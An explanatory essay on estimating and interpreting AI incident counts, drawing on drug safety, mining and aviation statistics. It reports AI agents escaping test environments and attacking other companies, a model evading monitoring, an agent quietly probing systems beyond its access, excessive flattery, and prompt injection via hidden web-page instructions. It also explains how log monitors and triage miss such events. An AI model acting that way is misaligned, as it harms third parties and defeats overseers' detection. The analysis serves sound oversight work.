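To estimate how many fish live in a lake, biologists catch some, mark them, release them, and later catch some more. The share of marked fish in the second catch is roughly the share of the whole population they caught the first time. The same method, called capture-recapture, works on lists of events.

Suppose (with invented numbers) that the landlord's file holds 10 gas escapes for the year and the gas company's call-out log for the same building holds 15. Three escapes appear in both. The landlord therefore knows about 3 of the gas company's 15, or 20%. If he also knows about 20% of the rest, his 10 escapes are 20% of the total, and the total is 50. In general,

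estimated total = (events on list A × events on list B) ÷ events on both lists

Here that is 10 × 15 ÷ 3 = 50. The two lists together contain 22 different escapes, so neither the landlord nor the gas company knows about the other 28.

The calculation assumes that the lists are independent, so that an event on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. If the careful tenants who ring the gas company also write to the landlord, the overlap will be too large and the estimated total too small. With 9 gas leaks on both lists, the estimate falls to about 17, and the landlord would conclude that he and the gas company had found almost all the leaks.

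The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor could serve as the two lists, but both get most of their material from the news, and Mengesha and colleagues think their sources overlap substantially. Suppose 1,000 incidents happen and the press covers 100 of them. Each database independently picks up 60 of those 100, and 36 appear in both. The formula estimates a total of 60 × 60 ÷ 36 = 100. Since the databases hold 84 distinct incidents between them, an analyst would conclude that they were 84% complete, when they held only 8.4% of all incidents. The method correctly estimates how many incidents reached the news, but the overlap can't reveal the other 900, which had no chance of being on either list.

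Errors in matching entries have the opposite effect. The OECD's software groups articles within a rolling four-day window, so later coverage of the same event can become a separate entry. If an analyst fails to match the entries across databases, the overlap shrinks and the estimated total grows.

*Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) applies a more careful version of the method to deaths at sea between North Africa and Europe, which reach the record through several reporting channels. The model sorts incidents into hidden classes to account for large shipwrecks being more likely than small ones to appear in every source. The paper estimates that the existing record includes about 62% to 81% of deaths and 53% to 72% of fatal incidents. According to the paper, some dependence between the channels may remain. These deaths are much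 better documented than AI incidents, and each range is still nearly 20 points wide.

For AI, it would help to have a second list of incidents that does not come from the press. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes that insurers build a shared database combining public incidents with their policyholders' private data. Companies file insurance claims to recover losses, whether or not journalists are interested, so claims should be closer to independent of the news. They would leave out near misses, which produce no loss to claim for, and anyone without a policy. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, recommends running mandatory, voluntary and public reporting side by side. If the agency collecting the reports kept the three sets separate before merging them, it would have three lists to compare.

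### Whether more reports mean more harm

A low reporting rate does not by itself make a trend unreadable. When an analyst divides one year's reports by the previous year's, a reporting rate that stayed the same cancels out. If the landlord hears of 5% of escapes in both years and his reports go from 10 to 20, escapes have roughly doubled, and he can know this without knowing that the rate is 5%. (With numbers this small, chance alone could account for some of the change.)

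If the reporting rate changes, the comparison fails. Suppose escapes fall from 200 to 100, but tenants report 15% of them instead of 5% because of the landlord's notice. The reports he receives rise from 10 to 15 even though the building became safer. California would have the same problem if it adopted a wider definition, because the count would jump in the first year regardless of how the companies' agents behaved.

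Publicity also changes the reporting rate. After a newspaper runs a story about a dangerous chatbot, it is more likely to run another, and readers are more likely to recognise what happened to them. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures by AI agents, warns that its counts "track who publishes". A single research site supplies the largest block of its sources, and a company with a good disclosure programme looks worse than one without. The databases can also generate publicity. Abraham and colleagues describe how a blog post about deepfake fraud from the AI Incident Database led, four days later, to a Guardian headline about what a "study" had found.

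Company filings show a similar effect. Allmendinger and colleagues searched the documents that firms must file with the US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The share of firms naming any harm from AI as a risk rose from 13% at the end of 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT, to 57% in the third quarter of 2026. Firms began to mention a type of AI risk on 972 occasions, and only 6% of these came within a year after an incident of that type at the same firm. Most firms seem to have started mentioning these risks because AI was getting more attention generally.

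Even if the reporting rate is steady, reports could rise because use has grown. Mengesha and colleagues therefore estimate exposure and harm separately for two periods and compare the changes. They call a trend "escalating" if use and harm per use are both growing, and "mitigating" if use grows while harm per use falls. They have two more categories for shrinking use, and they don't classify a case when the evidence is too weak.

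Their main example is conversations in which Americans seek support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They count a conversation as harmful if the chatbot encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them, and they compare 2024 with 2025.

The researchers began with the incident databases. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024, each about one person's suicide. For 2025 it had twelve, which together described between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Six of the twelve concerned individuals, three described safety tests, and three were composite entries, which summarise a pattern of harm. Two of the composites accounted for almost the entire total. One was about OpenAI's statement of how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking, and the other was about chatbot characters that promote self-harm. The OECD's monitor had 8 matching entries for 2024 and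 77 for 2025, but after the researchers removed composites and duplicates, only one case remained for 2024 and four for 2025. Depending on the database and the way of counting, the recorded increase was fourfold, nearly tenfold or more than five-thousandfold.

Next they built an estimate from usage data. OpenAI had said that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They combined this with the number of ChatGPT users, the American share of those users and ChatGPT's share of chatbot traffic to estimate about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. From OpenAI's figures on how its models respond, they estimated that about 60% of responses were bad until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% after that. This gave about 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

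| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases described in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 | at least 5,000 times as many |
| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Estimated relevant conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
| Harmful conversations per 100 relevant ones | 60 | 33 | down by almost half |

Harm grew overall while each conversation became safer, so the trend counts as mitigating. The estimates also imply that the share of harmful conversations reaching the database, even in summary form, grew 3,000- to 33,000-fold in a year. With reporting changing that much, the database's count can't show whether harm is rising or falling.

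Nearly all the data in the estimate comes from OpenAI. The company measured its models' responses on deliberately challenging conversations, so the 60% is probably too high for ordinary ones. That error cancels out if it is the same in both years. Extending OpenAI's numbers to its competitors introduces an error that does not cancel out, because ChatGPT's share of use fell from about 80% to 60% over the period. To allow for mistakes, Mengesha and colleagues ran simulations in which each harm figure could be wrong by a factor of two and each exposure figure by a factor of 1.5. The classification was mitigating in 58.6% of runs, unclear in 31.6% and escalating in 9.8%. This is modest support for the mitigating classification, but much better evidence than the raw counts could provide.

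The calculation is simpler where there is a mandatory record of exposure. Abraham and colleagues divided self-driving incidents by millions of miles driven and found that the rate was falling while the count stayed flat. They think this suggests that growing use, rather than worsening safety, explains the number of incidents. However, the fall could be due to chance (p = 0.27).

The overall share of events that go unreported can also stay steady while reporting of particular kinds of events changes. In the Mediterranean data, the share of deaths missing from the record stayed fairly stable, possibly because reporting of large incidents improved while the average incident became smaller. Similarly, the overall share missing from an AI database could stay steady while its coverage of chatbots improved and its coverage of agents got worse.

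### Events that someone has reason to hide

Some events go unreported by chance, because a doctor was busy or no contributor happened to read the right article. Other gaps follow a pattern. An FDA comparison of drug reports that consumers sent in directly found that the counties with the highest reporting rates had higher incomes, more doctors and a larger share of white residents. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (2023) updates an earlier review that found a strong link between underreporting and what health professionals know and think about reporting. These patterned gaps make reports misleading about who gets hurt, but an analyst who knows the pattern can partly correct for them.

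Deliberate silence is much harder to correct for, because companies may most want to hide the events that regulators most need to hear about. Suppose a company has 100 trivial faults and five serious escapes by its agents in a year. It reports 20% of the trivial faults, and each escape has a 1% chance of being reported. An auditor who compared the reports with the company's complete logs, without sorting them by seriousness, would calculate a reporting rate of about 19%. Putting that rate into the formula for five events gives a 65% chance that the regulator hears of at least one escape, when the true chance is 5%.

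Allmendinger and colleagues found some evidence that companies' disclosures follow their own interests. Of 1,901 incidents involving firms that file with the SEC, the firms reported only 33 (1.7%) in their filings. Firms named the relevant type of risk in their filings for 67% of system failures, such as crashes and security holes, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. These omissions are mostly legal, since firms need only disclose what would matter to an investor.

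The 1.7% is a poor guide to what AI developers hide, though. The incidents were already public, so the firms had little to conceal, and a firm may have acknowledged an incident outside its filings. OpenAI and Anthropic were not in the sample, and both voluntarily disclosed some of the events of 2026. The types of risk that firms named in their filings are more informative, because they suggest that firms write about harm when it threatens to cost them money. If an agent escapes from a test and hurts nobody, the escape costs the company very little unless it becomes known.

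People who use AI to do harm have even less reason to report it. Mengesha and colleagues tried their method on AI-assisted cyberattacks and on deepfake scams and could classify neither, partly because attackers don't announce their attacks and victims don't report the ones that fail. Failed attacks are near misses, so the record lacks the events that would be most useful for early warning. A model that evades its monitoring can also keep the company from detecting an event, so no one there can decide whether to report it.

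Capture-recapture cannot find events that someone has kept off both lists. An inspector with access to a company's logs could instead examine a random sample of agent runs, which would give a rate that doesn't depend on anybody's willingness to report. If 2 of 1,000 sampled runs were escapes, she could estimate about 2,000 escapes in a million runs, with a wide margin of error. But if only five of the million runs were escapes, her sample would have about a 0.5% chance of including any of them. To find those five, she would have to know the signs of an escape in advance and search all the logs for them.

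## Telling a new kind of failure from ordinary events

A regulator reading incident reports often doesn't know what kind of failure to look for, and many of the reported events would have happened anyway. People had heart attacks before any particular painkiller went on sale, and criminals committed fraud before there were chatbots. To know whether a report points to something new, the regulator needs the *base rate*, which is how often the event happens without the suspected cause.

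The landlord would have the same difficulty if one of his hobs gave off carbon monoxide. One letter from a tenant who smells gas is enough to alert him to a problem. But carbon monoxide has no smell, and it causes headaches, which tenants also get for other reasons. If he received 20 letters about headaches, he couldn't tell whether a hob was to blame unless he knew how many to expect.

### Comparing reports with other reports

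Drug regulators rarely know how many patients had a reaction, and they may not know how many took the drug. *Disproportionality analysis* avoids both numbers by comparing reports with other reports. It checks whether a reaction makes up a larger share of the reports about one drug than of the reports about all the others. Suppose a database holds these (invented) counts:

| | Liver failure | Other reactions | All reports |
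|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | 12 | 388 | 400 |
| All other drugs | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 |

Liver failure accounts for 3% of the reports about the new drug and 0.5% of the rest. Dividing one share by the other gives the *proportional reporting ratio*:

(12 ÷ 400) ÷ (500 ÷ 100,000) = 6

Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, set the minimum criteria that many analysts still use: at least three cases, a ratio of at least 2, and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts are from what they would be if the drug and the reaction were unrelated, in which case a value of 4 or more would turn up less than one time in 20. The new drug in the example meets all three criteria. If it were unrelated to liver failure, about 2 of its 400 reports would have concerned liver failure, but 12 did, and chi-squared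 is about 44.

Combinations of drug and reaction often meet the criteria. Evans and colleagues applied them to the 15 new drugs with the most reports in the British database and found 481 combinations that qualified between 1996 and 1998. Of these, 70% were known side effects, and another 13% were probably due to the disease being treated. The remaining 17%, or about 80 combinations, needed further investigation.

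General underreporting cancels out of this ratio, as a steady reporting rate does when an analyst compares two years. The ratio becomes misleading when reporting changes for one reaction and not the others. If a newspaper story about rashes prompted 1,200 extra reports of rashes from people taking the new drug, the same 12 cases of liver failure would be 12 out of 1,600 reports. The ratio would drop to 1.5 and the drug would no longer meet the criteria, even though its risk to the liver was the same.

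For the same reason, a ratio of 6 does not mean that the drug makes liver failure six times as likely. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) criticizes the growing number of papers that treat these ratios as measures of risk or use them to rank drugs. It describes the analysis as a first screen, after which someone must check whether the reaction is already known and read the individual reports.

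Small numbers cause a different problem. An analyst may be scanning thousands of drugs against thousands of reactions, and for most pairs she would expect far less than one report. If she expects 0.01 of a report and gets one, the raw ratio is 100. Bayesian methods correct for this by starting from the assumption that the drug and the reaction are unrelated, and moving away from it only as reports accumulate. One of them, the *information component*, is the base-2 logarithm of observed reports divided by expected reports, so that 0 means as many as expected and 1 means twice as many. A common version adds half a report to both numbers before dividing:

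| Reports received | Reports expected | Raw ratio | Ratio after adding half to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 100 | 2.9 |
| 12 | 2.04 | 5.9 | 4.9 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 67 |

The signal from the single report nearly disappears, but most of the signal from the hundred reports remains. Analysts usually also calculate a range of uncertainty and flag a pair only if the lower end is above what they would expect by chance. Another Bayesian method, the multi-item gamma-Poisson shrinker, uses the whole database to set how much it shrinks results based on small counts. Analysts using it usually flag a pair if the lower limit is at least 2. These methods correct for chance, but not for publicity or for patients whose existing illness resembles the side effect.

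A flag also doesn't guarantee that anybody will investigate. *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021*, a review of published signals from reporting systems, looked for later studies of 56 suspected new reactions. It found none that confirmed a reaction and one that found no association.

### When a few reports are enough

If an event hardly ever happens by itself, a regulator can do without the database and work out directly how many reports coincidence would produce. Begaud et al. (1994), in *False-positives in spontaneous reporting*, do this with three numbers:

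coincidental reports expected = patients treated × base rate × reporting rate

Suppose 100,000 patients take a drug, an illness would strike one in 100,000 of them over the same period anyway, and 6% of cases are reported (the numbers of patients and illnesses are invented). On average, one patient will fall ill by coincidence, so the regulator should expect 0.06 coincidental reports, and the chance of receiving three or more is about 1 in 29,000. Begaud et al. found that in most practical situations coincidence could account for at most one to three reports. They concluded that more than three reports of a rare illness such as toxic epidermal necrolysis, the skin reaction described earlier, are a strong warning.

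The same arithmetic shows how much a regulator can miss. Tubert, Bégaud and colleagues (1992), in *Power and weakness of spontaneous reporting*, calculated the chance of receiving at least one report of a new side effect and the chance of being able to conclude that it was no coincidence. Both were generally low. With the numbers above, they depend on how much the drug raises the risk:

| Effect of the drug on the risk | Patients who fall ill | Reports expected | Chance of at least one report | Chance of three or more |
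|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.06 | 6% | 0.003% |
| 10 times | 10 | 0.6 | 45% | 2% |
| 100 times | 100 | 6 | over 99% | 94% |

Spontaneous reports would probably not reveal that a drug makes a rare illness ten times as common. Tubert and colleagues infer that if such reports do reveal a new risk, the link between drug and illness must be strong.

The limb defects caused by thalidomide were so unusual that in 1961 a few doctors, each of whom had seen a handful of affected babies, could connect them with the drug without any statistics. Regulators now keep lists of "designated medical events", which are rare, serious conditions that are often caused by drugs. Cutroneo and colleagues report general agreement that spontaneous reports are the best source of data on these events.

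The reports alone were weaker evidence in the case of RotaShield, a rotavirus vaccine withdrawn in 1999, although its withdrawal is often told as a similar story. American infants began receiving the vaccine in the autumn of 1998. By 7 July 1999 the national vaccine reporting system had 15 reports of intussusception, in which one section of the bowel slides inside another, among vaccinated infants. Twelve of these infants had fallen ill within a week of a dose. Infants had received about 1.5 million doses, and a week after each dose adds up to about 29,000 years of infant life. In New York, before the vaccine, hospitals had admitted 51 infants with the condition per 100,000 infant-years. From these figures, *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*, by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), estimated that chance alone would produce 14 to 16 cases in the week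 after a dose, more than the 12 reported.

If doctors had reported every case, there would have been nothing to explain. But CDC knew that reporting was incomplete. If doctors had reported half of the cases, the 12 reports would mean 24 cases. (*Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals*, a guide for drug safety staff, suggests repeating this calculation with up to ten times the number of known cases.) The timing was also suspicious, since unrelated cases should have been scattered over the months after vaccination, although doctors are probably more inclined to report an illness that occurs within a few days of it. CDC also had reason to look for a link because, in trials before the vaccine was licensed, five of 10,054 vaccinated infants had developed the condition, against one of 4,633 in the comparison group. That difference could have been chance, but the advisory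 committee had asked for monitoring.

So the handful of reports led CDC to check sources that did not depend on anyone's decision to report. In the hospital records of Kaiser Permanente, a health care provider in northern California, the rate in the week after a dose was 314 per 100,000 infant-years, compared with 45 among infants who had never had the vaccine. A search of hospital cases in Minnesota found a rate of 292 for the same week. Both results were based on very few infants. After adjusting for age, the Kaiser data suggested a risk 5.7 times as high, with a range of uncertainty from 0.7 to 50. CDC called none of the three sources conclusive, but they agreed, and in July it recommended postponing the vaccine. In October, after further studies, its advisory committee withdrew the recommendation to use the vaccine, and the manufacturer took it off the market.

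### Heart attacks that looked like any others

More than 80 million people took the painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, between 1999 and September 2004, when the manufacturer withdrew it because it caused heart attacks and strokes. Many users were elderly people with arthritis, whose doctors saw heart attacks regularly and had no particular reason to blame a painkiller.

The reports gave almost no warning. Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018), in *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, went back through VigiBase, the WHO's database, to see when an analyst could have found the problem. The first report that named rofecoxib as the suspect in a heart attack arrived in the last quarter of 2003. The pairing of rofecoxib and heart attack crossed the threshold of 2 in the last quarter of 2004, after the drug had been withdrawn. Reports then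 increased sharply and eventually reached 2,422, and the measure peaked above 48. About 93% of the heart attacks in these reports had happened before the withdrawal.

An increase in a common event would be hard to detect even if doctors reported the event faithfully. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 patients would have a heart attack in a year anyway, and that the drug raises the risk by 18%. (The first two numbers are invented. The 18% is one of the estimates for rofecoxib in Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026), *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib*, and covers heart attacks, strokes and heart failure together.) If doctors report 6% of the heart attacks, the regulator should expect 60 reports without the effect and 71 with it. Chance alone typically moves a count of that size by about eight in either direction, so 71 would not stand out.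 Yet the drug would have harmed 180 people, more than in the example of the rare illness made 100 times as common, which would almost certainly have been detected.

A randomised trial can settle whether a drug causes heart attacks because the two groups differ only in what they take, so ordinary heart attacks occur equally in both. But the trial also needs the right comparison. A trial that reached the FDA in June 2000 found heart attacks in 0.5% of patients on rofecoxib and 0.1% of patients on naproxen, another painkiller. The first explanation was that naproxen protected the heart. In September 2004, a trial found more heart attacks and strokes after 18 months among patients on rofecoxib than among those on a placebo, which could not have protected the heart. There were 16 extra heart attacks or strokes per 1,000 patients with no history of heart disease, and rofecoxib was withdrawn the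 same month.

Active surveillance might have detected the risk sooner. Patadia and colleagues also searched European health records covering more than 30 million people, and found a strong association from the third quarter of 2000, when patients on rofecoxib had 4.5 times the expected rate of heart attacks. They warn that their method did not adjust for other differences between patients, and that getting access to the records could have added six to 12 months. Moslemzadeh and colleagues tested two study designs on British family doctors' records. One compared patients who had a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with similar patients who had not, and needed three years of data after launch. The other compared each patient's use of the drug just before the event with the same patient's earlier use, and needed two years.

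These studies found effects ranging from an 18% increase to more than a fourfold one, and any of them would have justified a closer look. But the researchers knew in hindsight which drug and which illness to examine. *Early detection of adverse drug events within population-based health networks* (2007) used old insurance data in the same way and detected four of five known drug harms after 13 to 39 months of monitoring, with no false signals for two harmless pairs of drug and illness.

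### Which AI failures stand out

An AI agent that leaves its test environment and breaks into another company's computers resembles the thalidomide cases. Such events have no background rate to subtract, and one confirmed case proves that the failure can happen.

An event that looks extraordinary in an AI developer's records can look routine to the victim. To Hugging Face, the July attack was a common kind of intrusion by an unknown party until OpenAI linked it to its own agents. The false murder tip in Philadelphia looked like spam. A regulator who hears only from victims will therefore receive reports of agent escapes that look like ordinary crime, and may never identify them.

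Fraud, outages and most cyberattacks look ordinary even when AI contributes to them. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that a bank deals with about 10,000 frauds a year, and that the total varies by 500 or so from year to year for reasons unrelated to AI. If AI tools enable 300 extra frauds, the bank can't detect the increase from the total. Counting the frauds in which criminals used AI does not help much either. They may have used a chatbot to write the emails in 4,000 of the frauds, but would have written most of those emails themselves without it, so this count would be much larger than the 300 frauds that AI added.

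Disproportionality analysis could still be useful for failures that are neither unheard of nor everyday. If 3% of the complaints about one coding agent concern deleted files, against 0.5% for other coding agents, the developer should find out why. The comparison has to be between similar products, since self-driving cars would show a disproportionate number of collisions if compared with chatbots. The method also needs agreed categories and hundreds of reports per model, and a developer may replace a model before that many accumulate. For now, companies are better placed to do this with the complaints they receive than outsiders are with the public databases.

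After a scandal, as with rofecoxib, people report old events as well as new ones. A regulator should therefore take the simple precaution of sorting reports by the date of the event as well as the date they arrived. If California receives many more reports of escapes in 2027, the dates of the escapes will help it tell whether agents are escaping more often or companies are finding old escapes in their logs.

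### Whether the AI caused the harm

The longest record of attempts to tell new kinds of failure from ordinary events comes from medical devices. American manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions involving their devices to the FDA, including devices that use AI. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) matched 943 such reports from 2010 to 2023 to a set of 823 AI devices the FDA had cleared. They found it hard to tell from the reports how serious many of the events were, or whether the AI was responsible for them.

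Two products, a machine that identifies microbes and a blood sugar monitor, accounted for most of the reports. Many complaints about the microbe machine involved wrong identifications, which can endanger a patient's life, but the reports seldom show whether they did. It is also unclear whether the AI was at fault, since many errors seem to come from gaps in the library of known microbes that the machine compares samples against. The file contained two deaths, both of people who used the blood sugar monitor, and both were reported as unrelated to the device.

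Babic and colleagues distinguish between deaths that occurred while a patient was using a device, deaths caused by the device, and deaths caused by the AI inside it. Reports often don't contain enough information to show whether a death during use was caused by the AI. None of the 943 reports gave the location of the event, 32% lacked its date, and 73% did not record whether the person reporting was a health professional, compared with 43% for medical devices in general.

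The codes are no more helpful, because the international system for classifying device problems has a single top-level category for software that covers both AI systems and ordinary written programs, as *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* describes. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found 489 reports: 458 of malfunctions, 30 of injuries and one of a death. They concerned only 36 devices, or 5.2% of those it examined. The lack of reports about the other 95% does not show that those devices caused no trouble.

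*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sets out what an investigator would need to explain an AI agent's failure: logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system and access to it, and details of the tools the agent used. Suppose an agent sends a customer's private data to a stranger. A web page may have contained hidden instructions, the developer's software may have failed to screen them out, and the agent may have misunderstood its task. Each cause needs a different fix, and more than one may apply. Public incident databases usually lack the evidence to tell which, such as the agent's written reasoning, because companies regard it as sensitive. The paper recommends that developers and the businesses that use agents keep such records and give them to investigators on request.

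Complete records do not always show what caused a failure. In April 2025 an OpenAI update made one of its models excessively flattering. The company had every log and all the training data, but could say only that several changes, each seemingly beneficial, may have combined to cause the flattery.

Logs also can't show which cases of a common harm would have happened anyway. If a drug raises the risk of a heart attack by 18%, it causes 18 of every 118 heart attacks among its users, or about 15%, but nobody can tell which ones. If the increase is 83%, as Moslemzadeh and colleagues found with their second design, the share is about 45%. Similarly, a transcript may show a chatbot encouraging a suicidal user, which is a failure in itself, but estimating how many mental health crises chatbots cause requires comparing crisis rates with and without chatbot use.

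Researchers could borrow the design that uses each person as their own control, and check whether people used a chatbot more in the days before a crisis than in earlier months. Heavier use would not by itself show that the chatbot caused the crisis, since people may turn to a chatbot when they are already getting worse. Patadia and colleagues tested the rofecoxib data for the same problem, because a doctor may prescribe a drug for the early symptoms of an illness that is later blamed on the drug.

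### Ten precursors in a million sessions

Base rates also determine how useful it is to search logs automatically. Suppose, as an invented example, that ten of a company's million agent sessions contain real precursors, and that a good monitor flags 90% of the precursors and 1% of the harmless sessions. It would flag nine real precursors and about 10,000 harmless sessions, so about one flag in 1,100 would be real.

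| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real precursors | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless sessions | 10,000 | 989,990 | 999,990 |

At ten minutes each, reading all the flags would take nearly 1,700 hours, or about a year of one person's work. If the company passed them straight to a regulator, the regulator would have just as much to read and would know less about the system. For this reason, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues recommend in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that mandatory reporting start with a narrow set of severe events.

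A much larger share of the flags would be real if precursors were more common. If the million sessions included 1,000 precursors, the same monitor would catch 900 of them, and about one in 12 of all its flags would be real. So a monitor that did well in a test where half of the sessions were dangerous may do badly in ordinary use, even if its error rates stay the same.

*Triage*, or sorting the flags by urgency, reduces the reading without adding any information. The FDA sorts drug reports by how severe the event was, whether it was unexpected and whether the drug seems to have caused it. Suppose a similar sort lets the company set aside nine-tenths of the false flags, along with two real ones that looked trivial. Reviewers then have about 1,000 sessions to read, seven of which contain precursors. This is a reasonable trade if severe precursors look severe, but near misses often don't. A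 session in which an agent quietly checked whether it could get into a system it should not have touched could easily be set aside and never read.

A second check helps more if its mistakes are independent of the monitor's. With the same error rates, it would pass 8 of the 9 precursors and only 100 of the 10,000 false flags, so one flag in 13 would be real. A third such check would leave about 7 precursors and one false flag. Each check loses some real cases, and none can recover the precursor that the monitor failed to flag.

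It is hard to get a second check that is independent of the first. A second language model that reads the same transcript will probably find the same harmless sessions suspicious. If it cleared only half of the false flags, 5,000 would remain. Drug researchers face a similar problem. *Cardiac arrhythmias associated with S1PRMs* counts a drug and a reaction as a signal only if four statistical methods all flag the pair, which reduces chance findings. But all four use the same table of reports, so a burst of publicity could skew all four results. CDC's checks on the rotavirus vaccine were stronger because hospital records and voluntary reports go wrong for different reasons. For an agent, the equivalent is a network record that shows whether the session connected to a machine outside the test. This record doesn't depend on anybody's reading of the transcript, and it would produce few false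 alarms because harmless sessions in a sealed test should make no such connections.

The company can also count flags by test run. Suppose that the million sessions belong to 10,000 runs of 100 sessions each, and that all nine real flags come from a single run. An average run would have one false flag. The chance that a given run has nine or more by chance is about one in a million, so there is only about a 1% chance of seeing this in any of the 10,000 runs. Nine flags that would be lost among 10,000 therefore stand out when counted by run, much as the 12 cases of liver failure stood out once somebody counted them by drug. This would help with an event like the attack on Hugging Face, in which hundreds of agents took part, but not with a lone agent. False alarms also cluster, since an odd task can set off the monitor in every session of a run, so a person would still have to spend an hour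 and a half reading the nine transcripts.

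## Checking whether small failures predict large ones

Even if every incident were reported and correctly classified, nearly all the reports would describe small failures. These can provide warning of a catastrophe only if small failures are related to catastrophic ones. Safety managers in other industries have assumed such a link for most of a century. Researchers have tested the assumption in mining, aviation and construction, and their results seem to conflict with one another.

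### Heinrich's triangle

In 1931 Herbert Heinrich published a ratio of 300:29:1, based on insurance records. For every accident that caused a major injury, he found 29 that caused minor injuries and 300 that hurt nobody. With the major injury at the top, the numbers form a triangle, known as the safety triangle or *accident pyramid*. In the 1960s Frank Bird added unsafe acts to the bottom of the pyramid and used it to argue that minor and major accidents have similar causes, and that luck decides how badly someone is hurt.

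People who cite the pyramid usually treat two claims as one. The first is that the ratio is stable, so the number of large accidents can be calculated from the number of small ones. The second is the *common-cause assumption*, that small and large accidents have the same causes. If every accident had the same 1 in 330 chance of causing a major injury, both claims would be true, and halving the accidents would halve the major injuries. But a stable ratio does not prove a common cause. A factory that doubles its working hours may double both its paper cuts and its boiler explosions. The ratio would stay the same, but preventing paper cuts would not prevent explosions.

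Nobody can check Heinrich's ratio, because his original data are not available. *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) also describes complaints that his categories were too general for anyone to repeat the study reliably. The best-known critic, the safety engineer Fred Manuele, objects mainly to the lesson managers drew from the ratio, that reducing minor accidents reduces severe ones in proportion. He argues that fatal and severe accidents often happen without warning from minor ones.

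### Near misses in American mines

Mining is a good place to test the pyramid because US law requires mines to report a fixed list of dangerous events even when nobody is hurt. The list includes unplanned roof falls, fires that burn for more than 30 minutes, explosions and failures of hoisting equipment. The near misses in these studies are therefore serious events, not minor mishaps such as tripping over a cable.

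Yorio and Moore followed 27,446 mines from 2000 to 2012 and checked whether a mine's incidents in one year predicted a death there in the next. In 668 cases, a mine had at least one death in a year. Mines reported an average of 1.76 near misses in the year before a death, compared with 0.12 in other years. Much of that gap is due to size, since a mine with more people working longer hours will have more of every kind of accident. Each extra near miss was associated with 8% higher odds of a death the following year, but only 2% once they allowed for hours worked and other injuries.

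Their results do not support a fixed ratio. One permanently disabling injury raised the odds of a later death as much as about 25 near misses did before the adjustment, and about 16 after it. (The paper gives a figure of 83, which comes from dividing one percentage by the other instead of compounding the effect of each near miss.) Injuries that made a miner miss work also predicted deaths less well than milder injuries did, the reverse of the order expected from a pyramid. The expected order returned when Yorio and Moore grouped mines by the number of days lost instead, so the shape depended on how they defined severity.

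*Lagging or leading?* (Yorio, Haas and colleagues, 2020) repeated the analysis with 24,910 mines and 413 fatal events from 2006 to 2017. After adjustment for hours worked, each near miss was associated with 3% higher odds of a fatal event the next year, with a range of uncertainty from 1% to 5%. The two studies share seven years of data, so the second only partly confirms the first. Only near misses clearly predicted deaths in both studies. Permanently disabling injuries did so only in the first, and less severe injuries only in the second.

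The 3% increase applies to a small base rate. The totals in the 2020 paper imply about 179,000 mine-years (one mine operating for one year), so the average mine had about a 0.23% chance of a fatal event in a year, or one in 430. One extra near miss raises that to 0.24%, and ten raise it to 0.31%. It takes about 24 to double the chance to 0.47%, which still leaves the mine with a better than 99% chance of getting through the next year without a death.

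The result is useful to someone who oversees many mines. Among 100 average mines, an inspector should expect a fatal event about once every four years. Among 100 mines that each had 24 extra near misses, she should expect one about every two years, so it makes sense to visit these first. But she can't predict a death at any particular mine.

Yorio and colleagues also found that in the year after a fatal event, a mine reported 67% more near misses, while its injuries rose by much smaller amounts that could be due to chance. They think miners and managers become more willing to report after a death, so the increase may not mean that the mine became more dangerous. This somewhat weakens the case for using near misses to forecast deaths. Some mines may have long-standing dangers that cause repeated deaths, and the first death would lead to more near-miss reports before the second. The reports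 would then appear to predict the second death even if they contained no new information about the danger.

### Airlines with more incidents and fewer deaths

Arnold Barnett, who studies aviation safety at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found no such pattern among airlines. In *Up Where We Belong?* (1997), he compared each major American carrier's rate of nonfatal events from January 1990 to March 1996 with the risk that a passenger on a randomly chosen flight would be killed. He calculated this risk by adding up the share of passengers killed in each crash and dividing by the number of flights, so a crash that killed a fifth of those on board counted as 0.2.

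Barnett found that airlines with more incidents tended to have a lower risk of death, the opposite of what we would expect if incidents warned of deaths. This negative correlation was −0.10 for incidents, −0.21 for incidents and accidents together, −0.29 for accidents alone and −0.34 for serious accidents. It grew stronger as he removed the minor events, although someone who believed in the pyramid would expect more serious events to be the better guide.

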